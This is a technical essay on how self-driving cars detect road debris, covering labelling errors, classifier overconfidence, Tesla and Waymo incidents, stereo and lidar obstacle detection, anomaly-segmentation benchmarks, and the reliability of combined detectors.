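People make mistakes when they label images of distant, blurred objects, and even rare random mistakes do damage when the threshold for flagging an object is low. If labellers mark one harmless leaf in 200 as "unsafe", a well-trained network learns that leaves have a 0.5% chance of being hazards. With a threshold of 0.1%, the car then flags every leaf.

Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If labellers always mistake distant strips of black tyre tread for shadows, the network learns to classify such shapes as harmless, and no reasonable detection threshold will catch them. Adding more images with the same mistake only raises the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

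Engineers also need correct labels to measure recall. A test set of 1,000 hazards and 99,000 harmless objects might have one wrong label in every 1,000, with one hazard labelled "safe" and 99 harmless objects labelled "unsafe". A perfect detector would then flag only 999 of the 1,098 objects labelled "unsafe", so its measured recall would be 91%.

Measured recall can be too high when labellers overlook the same hazards that the detector misses. Suppose a test drive passes 1,000 hazards and the labellers overlook ten in poor light. The detector misses two of the 990 labelled hazards and eight of the ten unlabelled ones, because poor light makes them hard for software to detect too. Its measured recall is 99.8%, but its true recall is 99%.

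HazardNet detected some debris that the human labellers had missed, and the scoring would count such detections as false alarms. Deciding whether a car should have flagged something can be difficult even after a crash. CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025) describes zooming in on a video of a Tesla hitting something on a motorway and still being unable to identify the object.

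Company crash records have a similar weakness. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA reported that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented Tesla from consistently identifying relevant crashes. The agency believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes as a result.

Engineers can reduce label errors by labelling an object when the car is close to it and copying the label back to the earlier, more distant images. They can also have people recheck every image where the detector and the label disagree. Neither method finds a hazard that both people and software miss, or shows what is under a tarp. Someone has to stop and inspect the object to find that out, which is expensive and dangerous on a motorway.

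### Features that mislead

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 tarps, of which 950 are blue, and 1,000 black tyres. A rule that calls blue things safe and everything else unsafe is right 97.5% of the time, so training for accuracy does little to make the network learn about shape or thickness. A network that learns this rule will needlessly flag black tarps and, more seriously, label blue steel ramps as safe, so the car will drive into them.

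Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, so it contained few yellow coats or vests. Koopman describes how a system like this can learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

Backgrounds can also cause a network to miss objects. In a 2018 slide, Koopman showed a detector that missed a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. HazardNet's results suggest the same problem, because the network trained only on staged debris scored 76.4% in the staged venues and 4.2% elsewhere. Choe and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to those venues. The network had also not been trained on synthetic objects, so the venues may not explain the whole difference.

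The usual remedy is to break the link between the misleading feature and the label. HazardNet did this by giving its synthetic debris random colours and materials, which forced the network to rely on shape. But the method can introduce new misleading features. HazardNet did not give the pasted objects realistic shadows or match the direction of the light, so the network may have learned to spot objects without shadows. That could explain part of the fall from 97.8% on synthetic debris to 35.4% on real debris.

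Engineers can test for misleading features by changing one at a time, for example by recolouring a tyre and checking whether p changes. This works only for features they suspect. Removing a feature can also discard real evidence, since most tyres are black.

### High confidence in unfamiliar objects

The classifier assigns every object a probability of being unsafe, even when the object is unlike anything in its training data. That probability is often close to 0 or 1, and the classifier has no "don't know" output.

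Many classifiers compute p from z, a weighted sum of an object's features, using the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Features common among harmless objects lower z. If ordinary plastic bags have a z of about −8, their p is about 0.03%. A sheet of polished steel may be even flatter and shinier than the bags, which could bring its z down to −12 and its p to 0.0006%. The classifier would then rate the steel as safer than the bags, even though its training data included no such object. A threshold low enough to flag the steel would also flag every bag.

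A classifier can therefore be well calibrated over a million encounters with familiar objects and still give a probability that is wrong by a factor of 10,000 for one strange object.

One remedy is to measure how familiar the object is, separately from how dangerous it looks. Schmidt and colleagues propose networks that give each label a weight, roughly like a count of supporting examples. The uncertainty u is the number of labels divided by the sum of their weights. With two labels, weights of 900 for "safe" and 100 for "unsafe" give a probability p of 10% that the object is unsafe, and u = 0.002. Weights of 9 and 1 also give p = 10%, but u is 0.2. The car could then slow down whenever p or u is high.

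Their framework uses a second check for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog. One version measures how far the image's features are from those of the nearest training images. Anomaly segmentation extends this idea by marking unfamiliar areas of an image pixel by pixel.

These checks flag anything unfamiliar, so they raise false alarms for odd but harmless objects. They can also fail when the car needs them. Tesla's driver-assistance software has a system that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver. According to Jalopnik, it failed to do so in time in nine crashes under investigation by NHTSA, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla later updated the system, but analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

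### Can a large fleet collect enough examples?

The best argument for trained classifiers is that a large fleet can find rare objects that no test team would come across. Tesla has cameras in millions of customers' cars, and in a 2020 talk Karpathy explained how the company used them. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article on the talk, describes a project to recognise stop signs partly hidden by leaves.

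Engineers noticed that the software's boxes around hidden stop signs flickered. They trained a rough detector of these signs on the images they already had, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to improve the main software.

In Koopman's harder case, which has 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet that drove 100 billion miles would meet about 63% of the kinds at least once. If engineers fixed all of those, the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million to 2.7 million miles. After a trillion miles, only about five kinds would remain unseen. Americans drive that far in less than four months, so a very large fleet could in principle encounter most of these surprises.

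The calculation relies on two weak assumptions: that the fleet recognises every surprise as worth recording, and that one example is enough to fix it. Tesla's engineers knew they were looking for stop signs, which nearly all share a shape and colour, but they could not have trained a detector for an object nobody had thought of. A car could instead send a recording whenever its driver brakes hard or swerves. This would catch some unknown hazards, along with many events unrelated to debris.

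Choe and colleagues' experience with debris was less encouraging. They staged their scenes because real ones were extremely difficult to collect, even with access to data from millions of customers' vehicles.

#### The 2025 Tesla crash

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts tried to cross the United States using the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road. Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) reports that their Model Y hit debris about 2.5% of the way from San Diego to Jacksonville, Florida. The passenger saw the object well in advance, but the driver took the wheel only at the last second.

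*Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) describes a Tesla that hit a metal ramp at about 75 mph without braking or swerving. Nobody was hurt, but the impact broke a suspension part. The repair estimate was more than $22,000, including about $17,000 for a battery that had a fault before the crash and that Tesla replaced under warranty.

Electrek gives the software version as 13.9, but it was probably 13.2.9, which Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9* (2025) lists among that year's releases. Version 13 was an "end-to-end" network, trained on the whole path from camera images to driving. Tesla says in *Article 39* that FSD learns to imitate good human driving. FSD is therefore not the simple safe-or-unsafe classifier, and the video can't show whether the software failed to detect the ramp, treated it as harmless or chose the wrong response.

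The crash does show that data from a very large fleet had not made the software reliable at handling debris. Jalopnik also reported at the time that a tester for the car-buying guide Edmunds had to steer a 2026 Model Y around debris by hand because FSD did not avoid it.

#### Newer versions of FSD

Tesla released version 14 the following month. Its release notes, which Electrek (2025) published, listed improved steering around debris such as tyres, branches and boxes. Several owners have since reported long journeys without intervening:

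- David Moss drove more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina, as described in Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026).
- The trip was part of a 12,961-mile streak. In Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026), Moss says that the car avoided paint buckets and several dead animals.
- In July 2026 he reported a streak of 20,000 miles with version 14.2, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*.
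- Another team completed a trip from Los Angeles to New York, as The Drive reported.

These trips suggest that FSD improved, but they can't establish a high recall. If a car meets one hazard every 10,000 miles on average, a detector with 90% recall would get through 20,000 miles without a miss about 82% of the time, and one with 50% recall about 37% of the time. People are also more likely to hear about a long streak than about the many that ended early. CleanTechnica (2026) also cautioned against drawing safety conclusions from small numbers and supervised driving.

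Williams's *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* (August 2026) describes a Tesla that did not slow for a fallen tree at night, so the driver had to brake. He said he tried the same spot three more times with the same result. Another owner posted a video that appeared to show his car hitting a large log at 32 mph.

Both cars were running version 14.1 Lite, a reduced version for older Teslas. Their cameras have 1.2 megapixels instead of 5, so an object fills about half as many rows of pixels. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about Tesla's newest cars.

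The fallen tree is more informative than most single cases because the driver repeated the test, and the software missed the tree all four times. If the software missed such trees at random one time in ten, four misses in a row would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. It is far more likely that something about this tree, or the light around it, caused every failure, in which case averaging over more frames would not have helped.

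### Waymo's collision with a utility pole

A classifier can also misjudge a very common street object. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

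- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the area where the car could drive.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The software had therefore detected the pole and misjudged it. The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which is close to the simple classifier's safe-or-unsafe decision. The error lowers recall as much as failing to detect the pole would have, because either way a hazard goes unflagged.

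Waymo did not report why the score was low. The pole's position is a plausible reason, since poles usually stand behind a kerb and this one stood in the roadway. Schmidt and colleagues would call that a contextual anomaly, a known object in an unusual place. If the position was the reason, thousands more images of ordinary roadside poles might not have prevented the collision.

Waymo updated the software in every affected vehicle by 3 June and added the missing road edges to their maps by 6 June. A correct map would have kept the car away from the pole even if the score had stayed low, but it can't keep a car away from a ladder that fell off a van five minutes earlier.

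A later safety recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven collisions and Waymo disclosed nine more, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the objects or how it responded to them, but did not say how many were due to each. Waymo already knew about the weakness and was working on it when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. The first of the 16 collisions was in December 2022, and the improved software did not reach the whole fleet until December 2024.

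## Detecting obstacles without naming them

Engineers can't train a car on every object that might fall off a lorry, so it has to avoid a steel ramp or a chain across the road even if its classifier has no label for them. The car often needs only an obstacle's location to avoid hitting it. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) express this mathematically in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. If a car must reach its destination without entering any area that an obstacle occupies, a planner with a separate outline for each obstacle will accept exactly the same paths as a planner with one map of all the occupied ground.

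The researchers also list four fatal crashes of vehicles with automated functions. In three of them, the system failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or the crash cushion at the end of a barrier. In the fourth, Uber's crash in Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian but kept changing its label for her.

Detecting an object isn't enough to decide how the car should respond. The car also has to predict which objects will enter its lane, and ignore reflections and pictures. Human drivers make mistakes too, so a car can match them without handling every strange object perfectly, but it has to handle most of them.

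Aurora calls its approach "No Measurement Left Behind". The software first picks out the sensor data it can attribute to sources such as known road users, fixed scenery, exhaust clouds and sensor artefacts. It tags the rest as generic objects, tracks any that move and predicts their paths without identifying them. The vehicle approaches generic objects cautiously. The first step is the weak point, because if the software mistakes the lidar points from a tyre for road surface, it won't tag the tyre as an object. Aurora's account gives no figures for how often this happens.

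A *generic obstacle detector* reports that something is in the way without saying what it is. The table lists three ways to build one.

| Approach | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Stereo images or lidar points | Places where a surface rises from the road | Misses objects that are low, distant or gently sloping |
| Unfamiliarity | A camera image | A score for how poorly each pixel fits the known labels | Flags odd-looking road and misses objects that resemble something known |
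| Vision-language models | An image and written descriptions | A score for how well part of the image fits each description | Dismisses a hazard that fits a familiar description |

### Geometry from two cameras

A pair of stereo cameras can distinguish a road from an upright surface without recognising either. Each point appears at a slightly different horizontal position in the two images, and this shift, called the *disparity*, is larger for nearer points. On a flat road, each higher row of the image shows a more distant strip, so the disparity shrinks from row to row. The disparity stays the same on an upright surface because every row is equally far away.

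Pinggera and colleagues built their detector on this difference. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a small patch of the left image and assumes that it shows road. It tries out planes that tilt by up to 25° from the horizontal, and uses each one to predict how the patch should look in the right image.
2. It then assumes that the patch shows an obstacle, and does the same with planes within 45° of upright.
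3. Under each assumption, it keeps the plane whose prediction differs least from the real image in brightness.
4. It marks an obstacle if the upright plane fits better by more than a set margin. It makes no decision about patches with too little texture to compare.
5. It groups neighbouring obstacle points into narrow upright boxes, or *stixels*.

In symbols, the software marks an obstacle when:

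ln p(images | best upright plane) − ln p(images | best road plane) > ln γ

Here p is the probability of the observed images given the plane, and γ is the threshold.

The cameras were 21 cm apart, with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. If they were 1.5 metres above the road, the road's disparity would fall by 0.14 pixels per row (0.21 / 1.5). At 20 metres, an object 5 cm high fills nearly six rows, over which the road's disparity would change by 0.8 pixels. At 85 metres, the same object fills little more than one row, so the software would have to detect a difference of less than 0.2 pixels.

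The researchers tested the method on their Lost and Found dataset, which contains 112 stereo video sequences of 37 kinds of object in 13 street settings. The method detected obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 metres away. A car travelling at about 29 mph can stop within that distance. When set to produce about three false stixels per frame, the method marked roughly 40% of the average object's pixels.

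Testing each patch separately helps on uneven roads. An older method first fitted one smooth surface to the whole road and raised many false alarms where the road was kinked. On one such road, the new method found a tyre that the older ones missed. All the methods missed a square length of timber in the same scene because it was too low.

### Adding a network that learns context

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) combined the stereo test with a neural network that labels every pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. Lost cargo varies widely in shape and colour, but it usually has road around it, and the researchers wanted the network to learn that context. HazardNet later used a similar idea.

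The combined system starts with every stixel that either detector reports. For each one it calculates three confidences: a from the network, b from the stereo test, and c from a simpler check of whether the disparity stays constant. If π is the assumed chance of an obstacle before looking at the evidence, the combined probability is:

p = πabc / [πabc + (1 − π)(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)]

Suppose the network is 90% confident, the stereo test 60% and the disparity check 50%. The researchers set π to 50%, which gives a combined probability of 93%, above their threshold of 70%. They chose 50% to favour detection, although a value based on the dataset would have been below 1%. With π at 1%, the same evidence gives only 12%, and the system would ignore the object. The formula treats the three confidences as independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same cameras.

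The table shows results on the Lost and Found test scenes, which include objects up to 110 metres away.

| Detector | Objects found | False stixels per frame | Frames with a false stixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo test alone | 55.4% | 0.573 | 28.0% |
| Network alone | 73.8% | 0.103 | 5.3% |
| Only where both agree | 42.1% | 0.009 | 0.3% |
| Where either reports an obstacle | 84.1% | 0.669 | 30.4% |
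| Combined probability | 82.8% | 0.496 | 24.4% |

Combining the network with the stereo test raised the detection rate by half compared with the stereo test alone. Most of that gain came from the network, which also had far fewer false alarms than the stereo test. Compared with the network alone, the combination detected another 9% of the objects but produced almost five times as many false stixels.

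The stereo test worked better than the network within 30 metres, and it found more than 90% of objects that filled at least 20 rows of pixels. The network worked better at longer distances, and in one scene it found two objects 5 cm high at 42 metres that the stereo test missed. In another scene, the stereo test clearly detected a small child on a toy car, but the network detected the child only partly because people and vehicles were labelled as background in its training data.

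The combined system found more than 90% of objects up to 50 metres away. A car travelling at about 48 mph can stop within that distance, but one at 65 mph needs 85 metres. The system found 82.8% of objects overall, so its rate beyond 50 metres must be lower than that.

These rates are also generous because an object counted as found if a single stixel matched it, a criterion the researchers call optimistic. Of the 35 kinds of object in the test scenes, 26 also appeared in the training scenes, so the overall rate is limited evidence about detecting new kinds of object. However, the rates measure detection in single frames, and a car gets many frames in which to find each object.

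The test scenes were chosen to be difficult, with unusual road markings and bumpy surfaces. The researchers report one false alarm every 2 km in ordinary driving, or about 8,000 over 10,000 miles. If a fifth of those were in the car's path, as in the stereo test, the car would meet one every six miles, which is far too many for a system that brakes hard at each one.

### Lidar with a proof

Bansal and colleagues wanted a detector whose abilities engineers could establish in advance. They consider neural networks too complex for this, so they analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm with simple, fixed rules:

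1. In each direction, the software starts with the lowest lidar beam and assumes that it hit the road.
2. It moves up one beam at a time and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one step to the next, the software labels the higher point as an obstacle, along with every point above it in that direction.

At a distance D, a beam that points downwards at an angle ξ from a sensor of height H is at this height above a flat road:

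h = H − D × tan ξ

A proof shows that the algorithm detects an upright object on a flat road if and only if either at least two beams hit the object, or one beam hits it and the line from the last road point to that hit is steeper than 10°.

Suppose an object 40 metres away is 22 cm high. The sensor is 2.18 metres above the road, as on the Waymo cars that supplied the data, and its beams are 0.32° apart. If a beam hits the object 20 cm above the road, the beam below it hits the road about 40 cm in front of the object. The line between the two points rises at about 27°, so the algorithm detects the object. But if the beam hits the object only 3 cm above the road, the beam below it hits the road more than three metres in front. The line then rises at only about half a degree, and the next beam up passes over the object at 25 cm, so the algorithm treats the object as part of the road.

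The minimum obstacle height that guarantees detection therefore depends on distance and beam spacing. With Waymo's lidar settings, it stayed below 0.5 metres at every distance up to 75 metres. The guaranteed detection distance can also determine a speed limit. A car that reliably detects an obstacle at 75 metres can stop for it from about 61 mph if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay.

The guarantee covers pedestrians, cars and large boxes, but not a strip of tyre tread 15 cm high. The algorithm may still detect the tread if the beams fall in the right places. The proof also rests on several assumptions:

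- Every beam returns a strong enough signal from the first thing it hits. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can surfaces that are very reflective, absorbent or transparent. Black rubber at long range may be a problem for this reason.
- The object is wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 metres this means about 18 cm.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the object. The roof lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so nearer objects need another sensor.
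- The face of the object is steeper than 10°. A shallow metal ramp could fail this condition.

The researchers extended the proof to sloping objects, raised objects, hills and small errors in measured distance. Each extension changes the minimum height.

They then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted frame by frame, of which 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the proof to apply. An automatic check confirmed 7,402 detections and left 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object, and the other ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes in consecutive frames.

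This is a good result for the objects in the data, which were mainly road users and much taller than most debris. The same obstacle can appear in many frames, so 7,565 is far more than the number of separate encounters. The study left out false alarms, so the result does not show whether a car could use this algorithm without braking constantly.

### Scoring unfamiliar pixels

In its simplest form, *anomaly segmentation*, which marks the unfamiliar parts of an image, has four steps:

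1. Engineers train a network to give every pixel one of a fixed set of labels, such as road, car or person. Many use the 19 labels of Cityscapes, a collection of German street images.
2. For a new image, the network calculates the probability of each label at every pixel.
3. The software subtracts the highest of these probabilities from one to get an anomaly score. A pixel that is 97% likely to be road scores 0.03, while one whose best label has a probability of 40% scores 0.6.
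4. The software marks every pixel whose score is above a threshold.

This works only if the network's confidence is low for unfamiliar objects. But these networks tend to be over-confident, like the classifier that rated a steel sheet as almost certainly harmless. If the network labels a tyre "road" with 99% probability, the tyre gets a low anomaly score and the system treats it as road.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes several methods that other researchers have tried for detecting unfamiliar objects. One is to paste objects from other photographs into street scenes and train the network to assign them low confidence. Another is to train a second network to redraw ordinary scenes, then look for places where its output differs from the real image. A third, RbA (short for "rejected by all"), flags whole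 regions that fit none of the known labels.

#### The obstacle benchmark

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two test sets of accurately labelled images for comparing such methods. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, including animals and strange vehicles. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with objects on the road ahead. It covers 31 kinds of object, and some scenes are snowy or at night. The researchers keep the labels private so that nobody can tune a method to them.

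RoadObstacle21 scores detection only on the road. Anything surrounded by road is an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Patches of road that merely look different, such as stains, count as harmless. The obstacles include tree stumps and sleighs, but also stuffed toys, which a car could usually run over without damage.

The usual measure is *FPR95*, the share of harmless pixels that a method marks as obstacles when its threshold is low enough to mark 95% of all obstacle pixels. Methods have improved greatly on this measure. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists an early method with an FPR95 of 46.4% on the obstacle set. The system it introduces builds on existing methods, and it lowers the FPR95 of one from 0.6% to 0.06% and of another from 0.5% to 0.05%.

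OoDDINO draws boxes around objects that look out of place, and an existing method scores how unusual each pixel looks. A third network then chooses one threshold for pixels inside the boxes and another for pixels outside. This lets OoDDINO mark pixels on weaker evidence where there is probably an object, without also marking specks of empty road as obstacles.

### What an FPR95 of 0.06% means

An FPR95 of 0.06% means about 490 false pixels in an average RoadObstacle21 image, which has about 2.07 million pixels, 39% of them harmless road. The strip of tread at 85 metres covers only about 50 pixels, so the false pixels could form ten patches of that size. They could also form one large blob, or a thin line along the edge of a real object, where they would not affect the car. FPR95 would be the same in all three cases.

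The 95% is also a share of pixels, and large objects have far more pixels than small ones. Suppose a test contains 50 nearby objects of 5,000 pixels each and 50 distant objects of 50 pixels each. A detector that marks every pixel of the nearby objects and none of the distant ones finds 99% of the obstacle pixels but only half the objects. A detector that marks 95% of the pixels of every object has lower pixel recall, but it would be much safer because it finds all the objects.

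OoDDINO's results look worse on scores that treat all objects equally. On the obstacle set, its two versions had object-level F-scores of 86.5% and 89.9%. Its first stage, which draws the boxes, had a mean average precision of 85% on medium-sized objects and 87% on large ones, but only 46.5% on small ones. The small-object result matters because debris on a motorway still looks small when the car has to decide what to do.

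A car that must match human drivers may need a recall of 99.9% to 99.99% per encounter, but FPR95 measures the false-alarm rate only at 95% recall. The bell-curve model can roughly estimate the rate at higher recall. Under this model, an FPR95 of 0.06% corresponds to a d′ of about 4.9, and the table shows how often such a detector would raise false alarms if engineers lowered its threshold.

| Recall per pixel | Harmless pixels marked | False pixels in an average image |
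|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.06% | about 490 |
| 99.9% | 3.6% | about 29,500 |
| 99.99% | 12% | about 99,000 |

A few dozen pixels may be enough to reveal an object, so the car does not need to find 99.99% of them. Tracking can also remove false patches that last only one frame. For these reasons, the table overstates how many false alarms to expect. But the hardest obstacles probably score much lower than a bell curve predicts, so the table may also overstate how well the methods classify individual pixels. To show how close these methods are to the requirement, researchers would have to report object recall at the car's stopping distance, together with false alarms per mile.

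### Results on other roads and in video

The same methods do much worse on other images. OoDDINO, with RbA as its base, had an FPR95 of 2.11% on 60 images from the web and 7.7% on RoadAnomaly21, where unfamiliar objects can appear anywhere in the scene.

Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, tested methods on video, since a real obstacle should stay in view from one frame to the next. They adapted 11 existing methods and added two of their own. The better of these, CC-SAM2, builds on SAM 2, a large model that can outline objects in video without naming them. It had the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets:

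| Dataset | Where recorded | FPR95 of CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|
| SOS | Germany | 3.69% |
| Apolloscape-Road-Obstacle | China | 3.90% |
| Lost and Found | Germany | 6.22% |
| LidarSOD | India | 25.56% |

These rates are about 60 to 430 times as high as OoDDINO's 0.06%. The comparison is indirect because Rai and colleagues did not test OoDDINO. They did test RbA, which had an FPR95 of 94.4% in their test on Lost and Found but 0.5% on RoadObstacle21. Yan and Elger list 10.63% for RbA on a selection of 100 Lost and Found images. Training and test images evidently differ so much that one FPR95 is not enough to predict how a method will perform on a new road.

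The low score on LidarSOD supports this. The researchers trained their models on German streets, and every method they tested produced many false alarms on the Indian roads, especially at night.

Even these results leave out the hardest objects, because Rai and colleagues removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels from SOS and Lost and Found, and smaller than 100 pixels from LidarSOD. With the Lost and Found camera, a strip of tyre tread 15 cm high and 60 cm wide falls below 225 pixels once it is more than 46 metres away. A car can stop within that distance only from about 46 mph or less. To stop in time at motorway speeds, it would have to detect the tread from farther away, where the test excludes it.

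Methods can also rank differently on pixel scores and object scores. On Lost and Found, CC-SAM2 had the best pixel-level FPR95 but an object-level F-score of only 14.7%. EAM, which looks at one image at a time, had an F-score of 46.7% but an FPR95 of 93.3%.

Using more video frames did not always help. Going from two frames to four lowered the FPR95 of CC-SAM2 on SOS from 3.48% to 2.71%, but using eight raised it to 6.13%. The labelled frames were about a third of a second apart, and a car at 65 mph travels nearly ten metres in that time. The researchers suspect that longer sequences would be more useful if the frames were closer together.

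### Vision-language models

A *vision-language model* learns from images paired with text, so engineers can describe in words what they want it to find. CLIP, a widely used example, learned from 400 million such pairs and scores how well an image fits each of several sentences. It can therefore cover a much wider range of things than a network with 19 labels.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to check possible obstacles. Their software outlines the road and looks for gaps, which are areas inside the outline that the network did not label as road. It crops the image to each gap and uses CLIP to compare the crop with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP matches the crop to one of these classes with more than 80% confidence, the software gives the gap a low anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it raises the score to 0.99.

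The method extends Maskomaly and needs no new training. It lowered FPR95 from Maskomaly's 2.84% to 0.41% on 30 validation images from the obstacle benchmark, and from 35.7% to 11.2% on 100 images from Lost and Found. On the 60 web images, FPR95 stayed at 28.9%. The improvement comes from the road outline and the CLIP check together, so these figures do not show how much CLIP contributed.

The researchers also tested broader descriptions, including "an unexpected object on the road". These raised average precision on Lost and Found from 67.4% to 75.0% but left FPR95 unchanged, so the extra wording apparently improved the scores of some objects but not the hardest ones. The broader descriptions made little difference on the other datasets. These results are limited evidence about stability, because the researchers did not test whether CLIP gives the same answer when the wording changes slightly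 or the car moves closer.

The software can also miss a hazard that matches a familiar description. It may give a fallen bicycle a lower anomaly score because the object matches "bicycle" well enough, although the European Union's rules list a fallen bicycle as an object a car must avoid. The car would then rely on its ordinary bicycle detector, which may have been trained mostly on upright bicycles.

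OoDDINO uses another vision-language model, Grounding DINO, to draw its boxes. When Liu and colleagues used the model without further training and treated everything outside its boxes as normal, FPR95 on obstacle images rose from 0.09% to 15.3%. Giving it maps of where the pixel labels were uncertain brought the rate down to 0.07%. So general knowledge of images and text was not enough to find road obstacles, but it helped when combined with evidence from a network trained on streets.

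Processing time also adds to the stopping distance. The stereo test took about 50 milliseconds per image in 2016, and the combined system that followed it processed 22 images a second. Yan and Elger call their method lightweight but do not report its running time. At 65 mph, a larger model that took one second to produce a result would increase the stopping distance from 85 to 114 metres. The car could start slowing while it waits, but the model would have to recognise the object from even further away to avoid any loss of time.

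Besides using a vision-language model to judge whether an object is familiar, engineers could in principle ask it whether the object looks soft or whether a car could safely drive over it. Neither study tested these questions, and the answers would still depend on the few pixels that a distant object fills.

### Finding the tarp as well as the tyre

A generic obstacle detector flags a crumpled tarp for the same reasons it flags a strip of tire tread. Both rise 15 cm above the road, so both can fit an upright plane or produce a sudden change of slope in the lidar points. Neither belongs to any of the 19 Cityscapes classes. RoadObstacle21 counts flagging the tarp as correct, so a detector could get a perfect score and still make a car brake for every tarp.

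Ignoring flat objects removes some of these false alarms. Suppose a car meets one hazard and 99 harmless objects every 10,000 miles, and 66 of the harmless ones are too flat to matter. A perfect obstacle detector would flag the hazard and the other 33 harmless objects. It would raise no false alarms on empty road, but only about 3% of the objects it flagged would be hazards.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake for all 34 objects. It should drive over one only if it has evidence that is about 30 times as likely to come from a harmless object as from a hazard. A generic obstacle detector can't supply that evidence when the tarp and the tread have the same shape.

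## Combining detectors and testing the result

No published test shows a detector with 99.9% recall at motorway stopping distances. But a car has many frames to find an object and can carry several detectors, so the whole system can miss fewer hazards than any one of its detectors.

### Gains from repeated frames

Suppose a detector has 90% recall per frame, and the car responds if the detector flags an object in any of five frames. If misses are independent between frames, the detector misses an object in all five frames once in 100,000 encounters (0.1⁵), so recall per encounter is 99.999%.

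But if one hazard in 1,000 goes undetected in every frame, using fifty frames instead of five won't help, and recall can't exceed 99.9%.

Frames taken close together are far from independent. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second, and a car at 65 mph covers about 15 metres in that time. To finish before the car is 85 metres from the object, the detector has to start about 100 metres away. The object looks only 18% larger at the end than at the start.

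False alarms also build up over several frames. The table assumes independent frames, with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate per frame.

| Frames that must flag the object | Hazards missed | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.12% |

Requiring a detection to appear in two or three frames removes false alarms from glints and sensor noise that last only one frame. It does little to prevent false alarms from a crumpled tarp, which can look like a hazard in every frame.

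A tracker can also keep following an object through frames in which the detector misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses a stopped-car scenario from Salay and colleagues, in which the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. Even if the detector misses the object in half of all frames, the chance of nine misses in a row is only 1 in 512, provided the misses are independent. But the tracker can't follow an object that the detector has never found, and it keeps false objects for up to 0.9 seconds.

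Salvi and colleagues did not include this benefit in their safety case. They put the detector's miss rate at 23% of frames, including an allowance for sampling error, and assumed that every missed frame would cause a crash. With one stopped car every 500 metres, that would mean a crash about every three minutes. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about 1 in 770 million. These results differ so much that a per-frame miss rate is of little use for predicting crashes unless engineers also know how the misses cluster.

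### Gains from a second detector

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of hazards, so a car that responds when either detector fires has a recall of 99.99%.

Now suppose one in ten of each detector's misses has a cause that affects both detectors, such as heavy spray. This is called a *common-cause failure*. Both detectors then miss 0.1% of hazards because of the shared cause and another 0.008% by chance. Together they miss about 0.11% of hazards, 11 times as many as independent detectors would. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would reduce only the 0.008%.

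A strip of black tyre tread could cause such a failure without any spray, because it is hard for both cameras and lidar to detect. Two networks can also share a weakness if the people who labelled their training data overlooked the same objects.

The dependence between two detectors can be expressed as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if both detectors always miss the same objects. If each misses a share p of hazards, then:

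share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

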